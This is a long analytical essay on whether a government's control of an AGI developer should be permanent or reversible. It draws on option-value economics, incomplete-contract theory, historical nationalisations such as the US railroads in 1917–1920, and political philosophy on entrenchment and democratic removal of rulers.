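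In an article for VoxEU, the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin argue that incompetent governments last partly because many regimes, including imperfect democracies, give key members of the current government some power to veto changes, and not only because people struggle to identify talent. A steward with a decisive capability could have a far stronger veto than any of these incumbents, though its strength would depend on which courts, soldiers and officials could still refuse the steward's orders.

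The risk of mistaken returns is easier to deal with if a country bars returns but keeps its officials removable. Suppose that whenever a steward loses control, another public steward takes over, with the same chance p of being good and no further chance of removal. Let r now be the chance that people wrongly dismiss a good steward. Working through the same steps, reversible control is better than permanent control by

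50p(1 − p)(q − r)

When q is greater than r, this is positive for every p between 0 and 1. At p = 0.95, with q = 0.8 and r = 0.2, reversible control is worth about 8.9 and permanent control 7.5, whereas permanent control was worth more in the original example. Permanent control was attractive there mostly because it avoided a mistaken return to private owners, a danger this arrangement also removes. If the officials can block their own removal, though, replacing them with other officials is no easier than replacing them with a company.

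### Two choices that may both be final

In the valley example, only one of the two choices was irreversible. With AGI, there may be no clearly reversible choice. If the state keeps the capability, the steward may become too strong to remove, and if the state returns it, the new owner may hide copies of the weights.

Environmental economists face the same problem with pollution. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that a country can't recover the money it spends on cleaner factories, which is a reason to wait, but it may also be unable to reverse the pollution, which is a reason to act early. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* likewise finds that these two kinds of irreversibility have opposite effects on when to act.

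Pindyck works through a case in which a clean-up policy costs $2 billion. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it at once, by $0.5 billion. But there is an even chance that the pollution will prove too mild to justify the expense, and people will find out in ten years. When the analysis includes this, waiting is better by $87 million. Pindyck then makes the damage somewhat more permanent by halving the rate at which the pollution naturally disappears, from 2% to 1% a year, and acting at once becomes better by $162 million.

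So even a government that values reversibility has to work out whether keeping a capability or returning it would be harder to undo, and the answer may change from year to year. While courts and elections still work and anyone can hide a copy of the weights, keeping the capability is probably easier to undo. If the steward is becoming hard to remove and rivals will soon have equally good models, that is no longer true.

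Pindyck also shows why deep uncertainty favours waiting. When he widens the range of possible harm from pollution without changing the average, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. The same pattern appears in the steward example. If a good steward is worth 25 and an abusive one −75, permanent control at p = 0.70 is still worth −5, but the value of reversible control with q = 0.8 and r = 0.2 rises from 1.3 to 7.6. People who disagree wildly about whether state control of AGI would be wonderful or terrible therefore share a reason not to make it permanent yet, provided that removal would work.

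### How long a bad outcome could last

A loss of 40 may greatly understate the harm from an abusive steward that nobody can remove. Past tyrannies ended, often within a lifetime, but Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could allow institutions to last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Past regimes have fallen for several reasons. Foreign armies defeated some, as when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years. Leaders aged and died, and their successors wanted different things. New technologies favoured new values, and soldiers or citizens rebelled. A regime that ruled the world with AGI might escape all of these. It would have no foreign enemies, its AI systems wouldn't age, and they could do the work of the soldiers and officials who might otherwise desert it.

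The regime would also need its AI systems to keep the same goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing copies of the original system in many places, with error correction to keep the data from decaying. For a difficult decision, the regime could start several fresh copies, explain the situation to each differently and let them discuss it. Copies that had learned less could check the work of those that had learned more. If some line of thought kept changing the systems' values, a sufficiently cautious regime could stop them from pursuing it.

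The argument has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but don't claim that anyone is likely to build one. They are more confident that it could store its goals and resist attack than that its AI systems would never drift from those goals. Their strongest conclusions also assume that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically, so they don't directly apply to one country's control of one company. Removing a cause of instability may also have less effect than it seems. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age.

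Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues have since examined it in far more detail, but nobody can test claims about lock-in by observation. It seems reasonable to treat very long-lasting control as a real possibility, even though we don't know how probable it is.

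The same technology could protect a right of reversal. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. AI systems that refused to help officials cancel an election would raise q. But the officials who install the systems might choose what the systems protect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States could reassure other countries about its AI, warns that a method for locking in state sovereignty could also lock in malicious principles. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI-enforced agreements could persist even if both sides came to regret them.

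### Losses too large to average

If an abusive steward could rule for centuries, the value of its rule might be −400 rather than −40. With q = 0.8 and r = 0.2, permanent control is then the best choice only when p is above about 0.99. But private possession is now the best choice until p reaches about 0.87, because removal still fails one time in five and each failure is ten times as bad. A larger loss therefore weakens the case for any state control that people can't reliably end, as well as for permanent control.

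This result depends heavily on the mild −5 for private possession. A company strong enough to defeat the state could found a lasting tyranny. If private possession were worse than an abusive steward, permanent state control would be better than a reversal that gives control to a company, whatever the value of p. People who disagree about permanence may be disagreeing about which of the two, the state or a company, could become a tyrant that nobody can remove.

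Some people would say that when losses are this large, a country should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, not the best average. The answer under that rule depends entirely on which outcomes are listed. In the original example, the rule favors private possession, because both kinds of state control could end at −40. Adding a corporate tyranny worth −60 would make private possession the worst choice, even if the chance of tyranny were one in a million.

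Koh and Sanguanmoo average over whether the technology is good or bad and consider the worst case only for what the firm knows and wants. A government could similarly average over p but use the lowest q and the highest r that the evidence doesn't rule out. If the lowest q were 0.3 and the highest r were 0.2, reversible control would still be best in the original example for p between about 0.67 and 0.78. If the lowest q were instead below 0.2, reversible control would not be best for any p. This approach seems sensible for a probability that nobody can measure until somebody tries to remove the steward.

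### Waiting can use up the option

Both p and q may fall the longer control lasts. Suppose the first group of officials is 95% likely to be good, and each handover carries a 5% chance that a good group is replaced by an abusive one that never leaves. After one handover, the chance that the current officials are good is 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%, which is slightly too low for permanent control to be the best option in the example with q = 0.8. After six handovers, or 24 years with four-year terms, the chance is just under 70%, and even private possession would be better than permanent control. So even if a country is right to trust its present government with AGI, making the arrangement permanent can be a mistake.

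The chance of removal may fall faster. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity." A world government's leaders might at first secure their power for only ten years. They could then use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. In the steward example, it would come when q dropped below r.

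Every year of state control gives people more evidence about the steward, but it may also leave them less able to act on that evidence. By the time they were confident that the steward was abusive, they might have lost the power to remove it. This makes the usual advice to wait and learn harder to follow.

Shorter commitments are one possible answer. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines a leading country that pauses frontier AI development for a month and then decides, knowing more, whether to extend the pause, and a global convention that adopts a constitution for only a year before renegotiating it. A reader, Jacob Watts, objected that a series of ever longer arrangements could itself gradually lead to lock-in. His objection is strongest if the people who benefit from an extension also decide on it. The objection is weaker if control lapses unless an independent legislature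 votes to renew it, although a steward strong enough to ignore the legislature could ignore the deadline too.

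## How an expected end to state control changes behaviour before it comes

In the dam example, the valley stays the same whether or not the country may later change its mind, but people adjust their behaviour to what they expect. If they expect the state to return an AGI developer to private owners, they may act on that expectation years beforehand, and a supporter of permanent control can count the resulting harm against option value. However, people also change their behaviour when they expect a permanent taking.

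### Investments that pay off too late

Suppose a security upgrade at a state-run developer costs 6 and brings benefits worth 2 a year for ten years. An operator with ten years left gets benefits worth 20, a net gain of 14. With three years left it breaks even, and with two years left it has a net loss of 2. An operator that counts only its own years in charge will therefore refuse such upgrades near the end of its control.

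That is the right decision if, for example, the upgrade is a fence around a government site that will close in two years. But if the upgrade would protect the model weights just as well under the next owner, the public loses benefits worth 20 to save 6. A steward who cared equally about the years after control is returned would still pay for it. The problem arises because officials manage budgets, and take credit and blame, only while they are in charge.

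The American railroads are direct evidence of this behaviour. The federal government took them over in December 1917, during the First World War, and the Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) required it to return them within 21 months after peace became official. According to *Railroads and Government* (Dixon, 1922), officials then approved a cost-saving improvement only if the savings would probably cover its cost before federal control ended. They ordered 1,930 locomotives and 100,000 freight cars in 1918. In 1919 they ordered 600 locomotives, and they started no new projects in the second half of that year, when the return of the railroads was almost certain.

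Spending fell partly because the railroads would soon return to their owners, but also because the war was over and a Senate filibuster had held up $750 million that the railroads' administrators needed. The approval rule is harder to attribute to other causes, because it referred to the end of control.

It is less clear whether the government also neglected maintenance. Under the act, it had promised to return the railroads in substantially as good repair as when it took them, and officials later expected the owners' claims for neglect to reach $700–800 million. By July 1921 the government had settled $226 million of these claims for $68 million, which Dixon took as a sign that the owners had exaggerated. He believed that the track had deteriorated but the locomotives had not. Neither side could prove much, because nobody had surveyed the railroads when the government took them.

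The same incentive evidently exists when the temporary operator is a private company and the state takes over afterwards. Under Britain's private finance initiative (PFI), companies built and ran schools, hospitals and roads, usually for 25 to 30 years, and most contracts then transferred the assets to the public sector. The National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020) warns that companies have an incentive to cut maintenance in the final years, because they can pay the savings to investors. Of nine public authorities in its survey that had already taken over assets, four were unhappy with their condition. The sample is very small, and the survey did not compare these assets with others that had no handover date.

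### Former owners and staff

Owners who expect their company back have good reason to hurry its return and influence the terms, and the railroads' owners did both. Early in 1919 they disagreed with the administrators about when control should end, and business groups joined in. According to *The National Chamber of Commerce*, the US Chamber of Commerce wanted the railroads returned to the companies as soon as Congress could pass remedial legislation. Dixon traces the new law's section on railroad rates largely to proposals from the Chamber and an association of investors in railroad securities. Congress also guaranteed the railroads' income for six months after the return, which cost about $668 million for the main companies that accepted.

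William McAdoo, who ran the railroads for the government, also lobbied Congress for another five years of control. According to a January 1919 newspaper report quoted in Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*, he thought 21 months was too short to plan and carry out improvements to the whole system. He also argued that an extension would calm railroad officers and employees, who didn't know who they would soon be working for. Congress refused. An AGI steward could make the same arguments, and they might be correct.

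AI researchers who expect their company to return to private ownership might save their best ideas until they can earn shares in it again. Former owners might keep leases on data centres, or pay a few senior people to stay available. This is speculation, and the railroads provide little evidence for it. Holding back these resources could slow the state project, but it would also leave the owners able to take the company back. If the state prohibits all spare private capacity, it gets some more effort for its project now but makes it harder to return the company later.

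### Foreign rivals and treaty partners

A rival government that expects weaker security under private ownership may wait until after the handover to try to steal the model weights. In the meantime, it could reduce its spying so that the handover looks safe while Washington debates it.

Something similar seems to have happened in Afghanistan, where international troops handed responsibility for security to Afghan forces at different times in different places. *Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) compares violence across areas at different stages of this handover. Insurgent violence fell sharply when Afghan forces formally took charge, then surged when the foreign troops physically left. The paper argues that the insurgents had deliberately held back to make the withdrawal easier and then took advantage of it.

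The motive is an interpretation that fits the observed change in violence, and applying either to AI is an analogy. Insurgents fighting over villages differ from a foreign intelligence service, and stolen weights could be useful on any date. A rival also gains nothing by waiting for the state to return the company if the company will then be as well protected as the state project was.

Permanent state control could also provoke rivals, but in a different way. A government that expects the United States to keep a decisive capability forever has no reason to wait for a weaker holder to take over. It may decide that sabotage now is its best chance, or put more money into its own project. Which effect is larger depends on whether the rival fears American companies or the American state more, and no historical case settles that.

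Treaty partners face a milder version of the investment problem. Suppose China loses 6 by opening its data centres to inspectors, and gains 2 a year from the limits on training that the United States accepts in exchange. If China expects the limits to fail after two years, when private owners take over, it would gain only 4 and should refuse. The treaty would still bind the United States after the return to private ownership, but American officials would have to make a company comply, possibly after a long court case, where before they could simply order their own project to do so.

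This concern is theoretical, and governments have partly solved it for other technologies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows international inspections of privately owned chemical plants. An AI treaty could apply to any developer above a certain size, whoever owned it, and inspectors could begin visiting private firms before state control ended. A treaty partner would then have less reason to care when it ended, provided it trusted the American government to enforce its own law against a powerful company.

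### When companies expect to lose everything

A company that expects the state to take it for good in two years has the same short horizon as an official who must hand it back in two years. If it expects no compensation, it won't pay 6 for an upgrade that will bring it only 4 before the state takes over. Making state control permanent may therefore improve the state's incentives after it takes a company but damage the company's incentives beforehand, and companies the state hasn't yet taken will keep worrying that it will take them too.

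Companies may also hide what they have. *Resource Curse*, a study of more than 16,000 firms in 84 countries, found that firms in industries prone to expropriation were less transparent where property rights were insecure. The secrecy made investment less efficient and slowed the firms' growth. Healy, Kuppuswamy and Serafeim likewise found in *What Impedes Oil and Gas Companies' Transparency?* that oil and gas companies disclosed less about their business in countries with more past nationalizations.

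These are real patterns across many firms, but they concern what companies publish about their business, whereas an AI company would be hiding research. The analogy is still worrying for officials who have to find out what companies have built but not released. If reporting a breakthrough leads to losing the company, executives will be tempted to report it late or understate it.

Moving abroad is another possible response, though neither study measures it. A company can copy model weights to another country in hours, and some researchers would follow them. But large data centres can't move, and a government could forbid the export of the weights. The threat to leave is probably most serious when it comes from companies that are still deciding where to build.

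Investors may care more about compensation than about how long the taking lasts. The railroads' owners could expect yearly payments of up to the railroads' average operating income over the previous three years, so a temporary taking did not ruin them. A permanent taking at a fair price might deter fewer investors than a temporary one that returned a company with nothing of value left. Spencer Ackerman's proposal to pay AI's owners nothing would frighten potential founders of new labs the most.

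If the state takes over an AGI developer permanently, the operator has less to fear from doing bad work. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a large public stake would give the government an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. A state that owned the only AGI developer would have an even stronger reason to rescue it. However, a permanent owner can still replace the people who run the developer, as the United States has done at Los Alamos.

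### Who decides what the contract leaves open

A government that leaves developers private and writes a very good contract may still face these problems. According to the theory of incomplete contracts, no contract can cover every situation, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever it leaves open. Economists call this a residual control right, and it normally belongs to the owner. If a contract requires an AI company to test a model for dangerous abilities but doesn't specify how long to test, the owner decides.

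Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) used this idea in *The Proper Scope of Government* to ask when a government should provide a service itself. In their model, a manager puts effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cost cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and effort on quality brings a net benefit of β(i). The contract can't specify any of these.

A private manager owns the facility and can cut costs without permission, so he keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm. If he wants to improve quality, he must persuade the government to pay for it, and the two sides split the gain. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change and shares the net gain from each. The government can also replace him and hire someone else to carry out part of his idea. If λ is the fraction of the gain that requires the original manager, he receives λ/2 of the total.

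Each manager keeps working until one more unit of effort, which costs 1, brings him exactly 1. The marks in the table stand for the extra saving, harm or benefit from that last unit.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | β′(i)/2 = 1 |
| Public employee | λ[c′(e) − b′(e)]/2 = 1 | λβ′(i)/2 = 1 |

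Suppose a lab could save 10 by shortening its safety tests, but this would harm the public by 9. A private owner would gain the full 10. A public manager with λ = 0.4 would get a fifth of the net gain of 1, or 0.2, so he has little reason to do it. If the tests could instead be improved by an amount worth 10, the private owner would get 5 for doing so and the public manager only 2. Private owners therefore cut costs too much, while public employees do too little to either cut costs or improve quality.

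Hart and colleagues argue that public ownership is clearly better when cost cutting does nearly as much harm as it saves and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have about as much incentive as private owners to make them. Private ownership is better when the harm is small, or when there is little room to cut costs and public employees have weak incentives. They think weapons production should usually be private, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation matters a great deal.

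AI development doesn't fit either case neatly. Skimping on safety could do enormous harm that no contract can describe in advance, but innovation is also very valuable. Hart and colleagues' discussion of armed forces is more relevant to a decisive capability. They imagine a private company that owns nuclear weapons and threatens to withhold them in an emergency unless the government pays. A general could try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general as soon as it becomes suspicious. With a company, it must wait for a clear breach of contract, and by then it may be too late.

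Public control of dangerous capabilities is safer than private control because somebody can fire the general in charge. That is a good argument for public control, and also an argument against making any steward permanent. If nobody can fire the officials who hold an AGI, public control loses this advantage over control by a private company.

The general theory doesn't imply permanence either, because which owner is better depends on harm, innovation and incentives, all of which can change. If researchers learned to specify good safety testing precisely, AI would be more like weapons production. Hart and colleagues also note that a government may own a prison but sell the right to run it for a fixed number of years. The company then has the residual control rights for that period, so ownership and control can end at different times.

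In their basic model, Hart and colleagues assume that officials serve the public. When they drop that assumption, the result can be too much privatisation or too little. A corrupt politician prefers to sell, because a private buyer will pay a large bribe for the strong position that ownership gives it in later bargaining. A public manager would pay nothing, because the government could replace them before signing any contract. The same motive could lead a politician to return an AGI developer to private hands when the state should keep control. Politicians who instead want jobs for their supporters keep too much in public hands. All of this is theory, though Hart and colleagues cite several studies in which private companies collected rubbish more efficiently than public ones, as their model predicts.

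### Making an end date less harmful

The simplest remedy is to pay the temporary operator for whatever value remains. If the upgrade costs 6 and lasts ten years, an operator who leaves after two years has used a fifth of it, so the next owner could pay 4.8 for the rest. Together with the benefits worth 4, the operator gets 8.8, which is more than the upgrade cost, so it has a reason to make it.

The railroad act had a similar provision, which let the government charge improvements to the owners and recover the money with interest. Officials still approved cost-saving improvements only if they would pay for themselves before the railroads were returned. The government had to advance the money first, and the owners bitterly fought paying wartime prices for equipment that some of them said they didn't need. An AI company could object in the same way to paying for a security system that the state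 had designed. Payment should work better for data centres, which have a market price, than for models that may be obsolete within months.

Inspection can help in cases where payment doesn't. The National Audit Office found that half of its survey respondents kept no register of the assets they were due to receive, and that public bodies had few remedies once a contract had ended. It cites official advice to start preparing seven years before a contract ends. Some authorities could withhold part of the monthly payment until the company finished its repairs. A legislature could also order an inspection of a developer's security on the day the state takes over and every year after that, and withhold money if the results get worse.

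A staged handover would return civilian products first and the more dangerous work later, if at all, so officials could stop if something went wrong. But Afghanistan suggests that a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that later stages would be safe, since anyone who wants those stages, whether a returning owner or a foreign rival, has a reason to behave well until they happen. Officials would learn more from having their own testers attempt break-ins than from a year without reported attacks.

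A state could also review its control regularly, with no fixed end date. Suppose reviewers decide at the end of each year whether to continue state control, and the operator thinks the chance that they will end it is the same every year.

| Arrangement | Benefit the operator expects from an upgrade that costs 6 |
|---|---|
| Control ends in four years | 8 |
| Control ends in two years | 4 |
| Control ends in two years, next owner pays for the rest | 8.8 |
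| Yearly review, 25% chance of ending control | 7.5 |
| Yearly review, 40% chance of ending control | 5.0 |

The upgrade is worth making as long as the chance of ending control at each review is below about a third. This incentive doesn't collapse over time, because there is no known final year. Rivals also have no known end date to plan around. Lobbyists, though, get a new opportunity at every review, and a treaty partner still can't tell how long the state will control the developer.

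Reviews could also become a formality if every year of state control made it harder to return to private control. Dixon feared this when McAdoo asked for five more years of control of the railroads. He thought that by the end of that period the railroads would owe the government more than they could carry, and nationalization would be the obvious alternative.

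## Whether a democracy may bind its successors to state control

Congress refused to give William McAdoo five more years of control over the railroads, but a later Congress could have granted them. Permanent state control of AGI would deny later voters that kind of choice. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether people can permanently give up power.

### A grant or a trust

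Thomas Hobbes thought a people could bind its successors to a government. In *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines people agreeing with one another to obey a sovereign, which can be a single ruler or an assembly. In the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* (Standard Ebooks), he gives two reasons why they can't take back the power they give it. The subjects made their agreement only with each other, so the sovereign has no promise to break. And if some people said the sovereign had broken a promise while others denied it, no judge could settle the dispute, so they would have to fight.

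Hobbes also thought a sovereign must never give away the armed forces. Whoever commands them is sovereign "without other institution", and a ruler who hands them over gains nothing by keeping the courts, because nobody can enforce their judgments. On this view, a government that returned a decisive capability to a company would make the company the new sovereign.

Even so, Hobbes does little to support the case for a permanent steward. His sovereign can be an assembly, and it chooses its own ministers and outranks any general it appoints. If the sovereign is an elected legislature, it can dismiss the officials who run an AGI project at any time. Hobbes also argues that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because the rulers' own strength comes from their subjects' vigour. That would be less true of a government that relied on AI for its work and defence.

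John Locke, writing a generation later, treated political power as a trust. In *Second Treatise, Chapters 16-19* (Teaching American History), he argues that legislators forfeit their power if they try to seize absolute control over people's lives and property, or to put it "into the hands of any other". The people may then set up a new legislature. They also judge whether the legislators have broken the trust, just as anyone who appoints a deputy may decide that the deputy has failed. Locke admits that if the ruler rejects the people's judgment, only force is left.

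Locke's rule would forbid a steward from using AGI to govern unchecked, and would also forbid a legislature from giving AGI to a company able to do the same. He says forfeited power goes back to the community, which can place it in new hands, and that it never returns to separate individuals as long as the society lasts. Locke meant political authority, not software, but a decisive capability would come close to being political authority.

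Locke argues that people may prevent tyranny as well as escape it, since it is "mockery" to tell them to defend their freedom once they are in chains. This right to prevention matters if a steward might soon become too strong to remove. But Locke also expects people to tolerate many mistakes and to rebel only after a long series of abuses, and a steward with AGI might be able to impose tyranny without such a series.

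Another limit of Locke's theory is that people can't take back power from a legislature they created with no end date unless it betrays their trust. A government that controlled AGI without betraying that trust could therefore keep control even if most people wanted a change.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter written from Paris on 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it during their lives but can't bind the people who come after them.

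He worked out how long a commitment could last. Using a French mortality table, he imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year. It would always contain 348,417 people over 21, and half of those alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After about 19 years, then, most of the adults who could have agreed to a law would be gone. Jefferson concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire by then. (The same calculation would give a longer term today, because people live longer.)

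Jefferson expected the objection that a later generation can repeal any law it dislikes. He replied that a power to repeal is not equivalent to an expiry date, because unequal representation, factions and bribery can all stop a majority from getting its way. Officials and contractors who profited from state control of AGI would only have to block the repeal of an ordinary law, but they would have to win a new vote to renew one that expired. Jefferson's expiry rule would also end a company's perpetual rights, since he lists perpetual monopolies among the things that lapse.

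James Madison disagreed. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes his reply that the living own the earth only in its natural state, and that those who benefit from improvements made by the dead take on an obligation in return. AGI would be such an improvement, so a generation that inherits it could fairly inherit duties too, such as guarding the weights or keeping a treaty that made AGI safer to build. Madison also warned of "the most violent struggles" as laws neared their expiry, and *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) uses the letter containing that warning to defend long-lasting laws.

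If the state's control of a decisive AGI model lapsed because the two houses of Congress couldn't agree on a renewal, the model might pass to private owners even though most voters wanted the state to keep it. Jefferson's worry about factions would then count against his own rule. A country could avoid this by letting the officials' mandate expire but not the ban on private possession.

### Removing rulers without bloodshed

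In *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) asks how a state can be set up so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. He thinks it is a mistake to argue instead about who has the right to rule. The best method he knows is a majority vote to dismiss the government. He claims only that dictatorship is certainly evil, not that majorities are usually right.

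Popper adds that no majority, however large, should be able to abandon this arrangement. Voters therefore couldn't legitimately give AGI to a government on terms that made the government impossible to remove, even if they all agreed. But his principle doesn't entitle them to return AGI to a company, and it would count against doing so if the company could become a ruler nobody could dismiss. He also complains that civil servants are very hard to hold to account. Voting out a president would achieve little if the same officials went on running the AGI project.

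The political scientist Adam Przeworski builds the same idea into his definition of democracy. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, he writes that a regime is democratic if and only if people are free to choose and remove governments. In an earlier essay, *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, he explains why this freedom can keep the peace. He imagines a country that picks its government by tossing a coin. Voters there can't reward good conduct, but losers who expect to win a later toss may still prefer waiting to fighting.

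Przeworski argues that political rivals would not be safe signing a contract that divided everything according to their strength and let one of them rule. The ruler would have residual control, the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open, as the owner does in Hart and colleagues' theory. The ruler could use that power to weaken the others until the contract no longer protected them. Rivals are safer if they take turns holding that control. A permanent AGI steward would be dangerous for the same reason, even under a very detailed charter.

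Przeworski thinks votes also show roughly who would win a fight, which discourages losers from rebelling and winners from taking too much. He notes that this no longer works once war becomes professional and technical. A decisive capability would be an extreme case, since even 70% of voters might be unable to defeat the officials who held it.

Governments are often removed peacefully, but this is far from guaranteed even without AGI. Since the Second World War, power has changed hands through 555 elections and 320 coups, according to Przeworski's lecture slides in *Democracy* (2024).

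### Binding the future to keep it free

Supporters of permanence can reply that every constitution binds later voters, often for good reasons. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Jon Elster compares this kind of self-binding, which philosophers call precommitment, to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Stephen Holmes argues in *Passions and Constraint* (1995) that constitutional limits can make democracy possible as well as restrict it. For example, a rule that guarantees regular elections stops the current majority from silencing a future one. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) cites both books for the view that constitutions protect lasting commitments from shortsighted decisions.

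Voters could apply the same reasoning to AGI. They might foresee that a government short of money will one day get a trillion-dollar offer for a decisive model, and forbid the sale while they are thinking clearly.

The comparison with Ulysses has weaknesses, however. Ulysses had himself tied up, but a constitution mostly binds other people, as Elster himself later stressed. The sailors also untied Ulysses once the ship had passed the Sirens, so the story supports a restriction that ends when the danger does.

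Holmes's argument covers only rules that leave later voters able to govern themselves. It covers a ban on cancelling elections but not a ban on dismissing the officials who hold AGI, which would take that ability away. It would also cover a ban on selling a decisive capability if the buyer could use it to overpower the elected government.

Laws against private armies are the closest familiar example. In 1879 Illinois banned groups from forming military companies, or drilling and parading with arms in towns, without the governor's permission. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886). Few people think such bans are undemocratic, even though some have lasted for more than a century.

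But the Illinois ban didn't bind anyone's successors, because the legislature could repeal it in any session. Levinson and Sachs similarly don't consider laws against murder entrenched, since a majority would support them today. A ban on private possession of decisive AI could last in the same way, with each new majority choosing to keep it. Its supporters would then lack only protection against a future majority that changed its mind, wisely or not.

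### Formal and practical entrenchment

American lawyers generally agree that Congress can't pass a law that the next Congress can't repeal. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio's legislature could move a county seat from the town of Canfield, even though an earlier law had "permanently established" it there, because every legislature has the same power as its predecessors. A later Congress could presumably repeal an act that declared state control of AGI permanent. Formally binding later Congresses would take a constitutional amendment.

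Levinson and Sachs think this rule misses much of what politicians do. Formal entrenchment uses the legal rules for elections or changing laws, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal. Practical entrenchment, which they call functional, leaves those rules alone but makes change politically difficult. Congress could repeal Social Security by an ordinary vote, but the program created millions of beneficiaries who would fight to keep it. Franklin Roosevelt intended this and boasted that no politician could ever scrap the program. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature weakened the state's public-sector unions, which mostly helped Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor.

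State control of AGI could become entrenched in the same way. If the government paid every resident a dividend from its AI shares, as Alaska does with its oil fund, residents would have a reason to oppose selling them. Putting data centres in many congressional districts would win over their representatives. Merging the private labs into a state project would remove the companies most likely to lobby for a return to private control. None of these measures requires a law that can't be repealed, and courts would have little reason to object.

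The dividend wouldn't always count as entrenchment, though. If it made most people genuinely prefer state control, Levinson and Sachs would say that democracy was working normally. They use the word only when something prevents the present majority from getting what it wants. For instance, most voters might want to sell the shares but lose to a well-organized group of contractors.

Posner and Vermeule agree that the two kinds of entrenchment are similar and conclude that legislatures should be free to use both, within constitutional limits. Suppose one Congress bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. Another replaces the park's smooth paths with gravel, and a later majority doesn't want to pay for repaving. Nobody can cycle in the park in either case, so Posner and Vermeule see no reason to allow the gravel but forbid the two-thirds rule.

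They also argue that formal entrenchment can be the milder choice. A Congress that wants to convince foreign enemies of its resolve could protect a large military budget with a two-thirds rule, or station troops abroad that later governments would find politically difficult to withdraw. Later majorities might prefer the budget rule. Similarly, a Congress that wanted to keep decisive AI out of private hands but couldn't entrench a ban might break up the private labs instead. Rebuilding the labs would take longer than lifting an entrenched ban, which two thirds of a later Congress could do in a day. Supermajority rules, which appear in some current proposals, may therefore leave later voters more freedom than the likely alternative.

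Critics of legislative entrenchment object that later legislatures know more, which is the option-value argument, and that entrenchment lets a majority with extreme views do lasting damage. The gravel example is also too reassuring, because a later majority can always pay for new paving, but a steward with a decisive capability might refuse to leave at any price. Posner and Vermeule point out that a constitutional amendment could still override an entrenched law, but that works only if the officials in charge obey the amendment.

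### Private owners bind later voters too

One objection to the democratic argument against permanence is that returning a developer to private owners would also bind later voters. If Congress returned a developer to its shareholders in 2032 and voters wanted it back in 2036, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation. For a company as valuable as OpenAI, that would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

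The contract returning an AGI developer could bind later Congresses further. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts with several savings institutions after Congress changed the rules that applied to them. Levinson and Sachs quote a warning that opponents of regulation could sign contracts promising to reimburse companies for the cost of any future rules. If a returned AGI developer had such a contract, a later Congress could still pass a safety law, but taxpayers would have to reimburse the company for the cost of complying.

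Posner and Vermeule use government contracts to challenge everyone who objects to entrenchment. If one legislature may never bind the next, they ask, why should a government have to pay its predecessors' debts? Jefferson consistently held that it shouldn't, beyond what the generation that borrowed the money could have repaid in its own time. He thought a later generation could also cancel perpetual privileges. Even holders who had bought them honestly would have no right to compensation, though the government might grant it out of generosity. Few investors would pay much for an AGI developer if a later government could cancel what they had bought without owing them compensation.

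American law doesn't go as far as Jefferson, but it does limit how far a government can bind later voters. The Supreme Court has held that a state can't bargain away its police power (its general power to protect health and safety) or its power to take property for public use. Later voters could therefore still regulate a developer that had been returned to private ownership, or buy it back. Property rights would make that change of policy expensive, but voters could still make it, which irreversible state control by definition would not allow.

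That difference disappears if the company has a decisive capability, because it could refuse both the regulation and the payment. The objection therefore refutes the idea that private ownership is the natural democratic default. But it doesn't justify a permanent steward, because later voters need to be able to control whoever holds the capability, whether a company or the state.

### What each election would be worth

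Irreversible state control of AGI could also make elections more dangerous for voters. The American Interest's *Why the Elections Must Go On* (2020) describes it as remarkable that losing parties accept defeat at all, when government spending is about half of GDP in many European countries. In Przeworski's theory, they accept it because they may win next time. AGI could make winning far more valuable, and if control were irreversible, the losers might not get another chance to win it.

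In a hypothetical example, two parties have equal chances of winning every election. Running the state's AGI is worth 10 units per term to the party in office and nothing to the other, and each term counts 80% as much as the one before.

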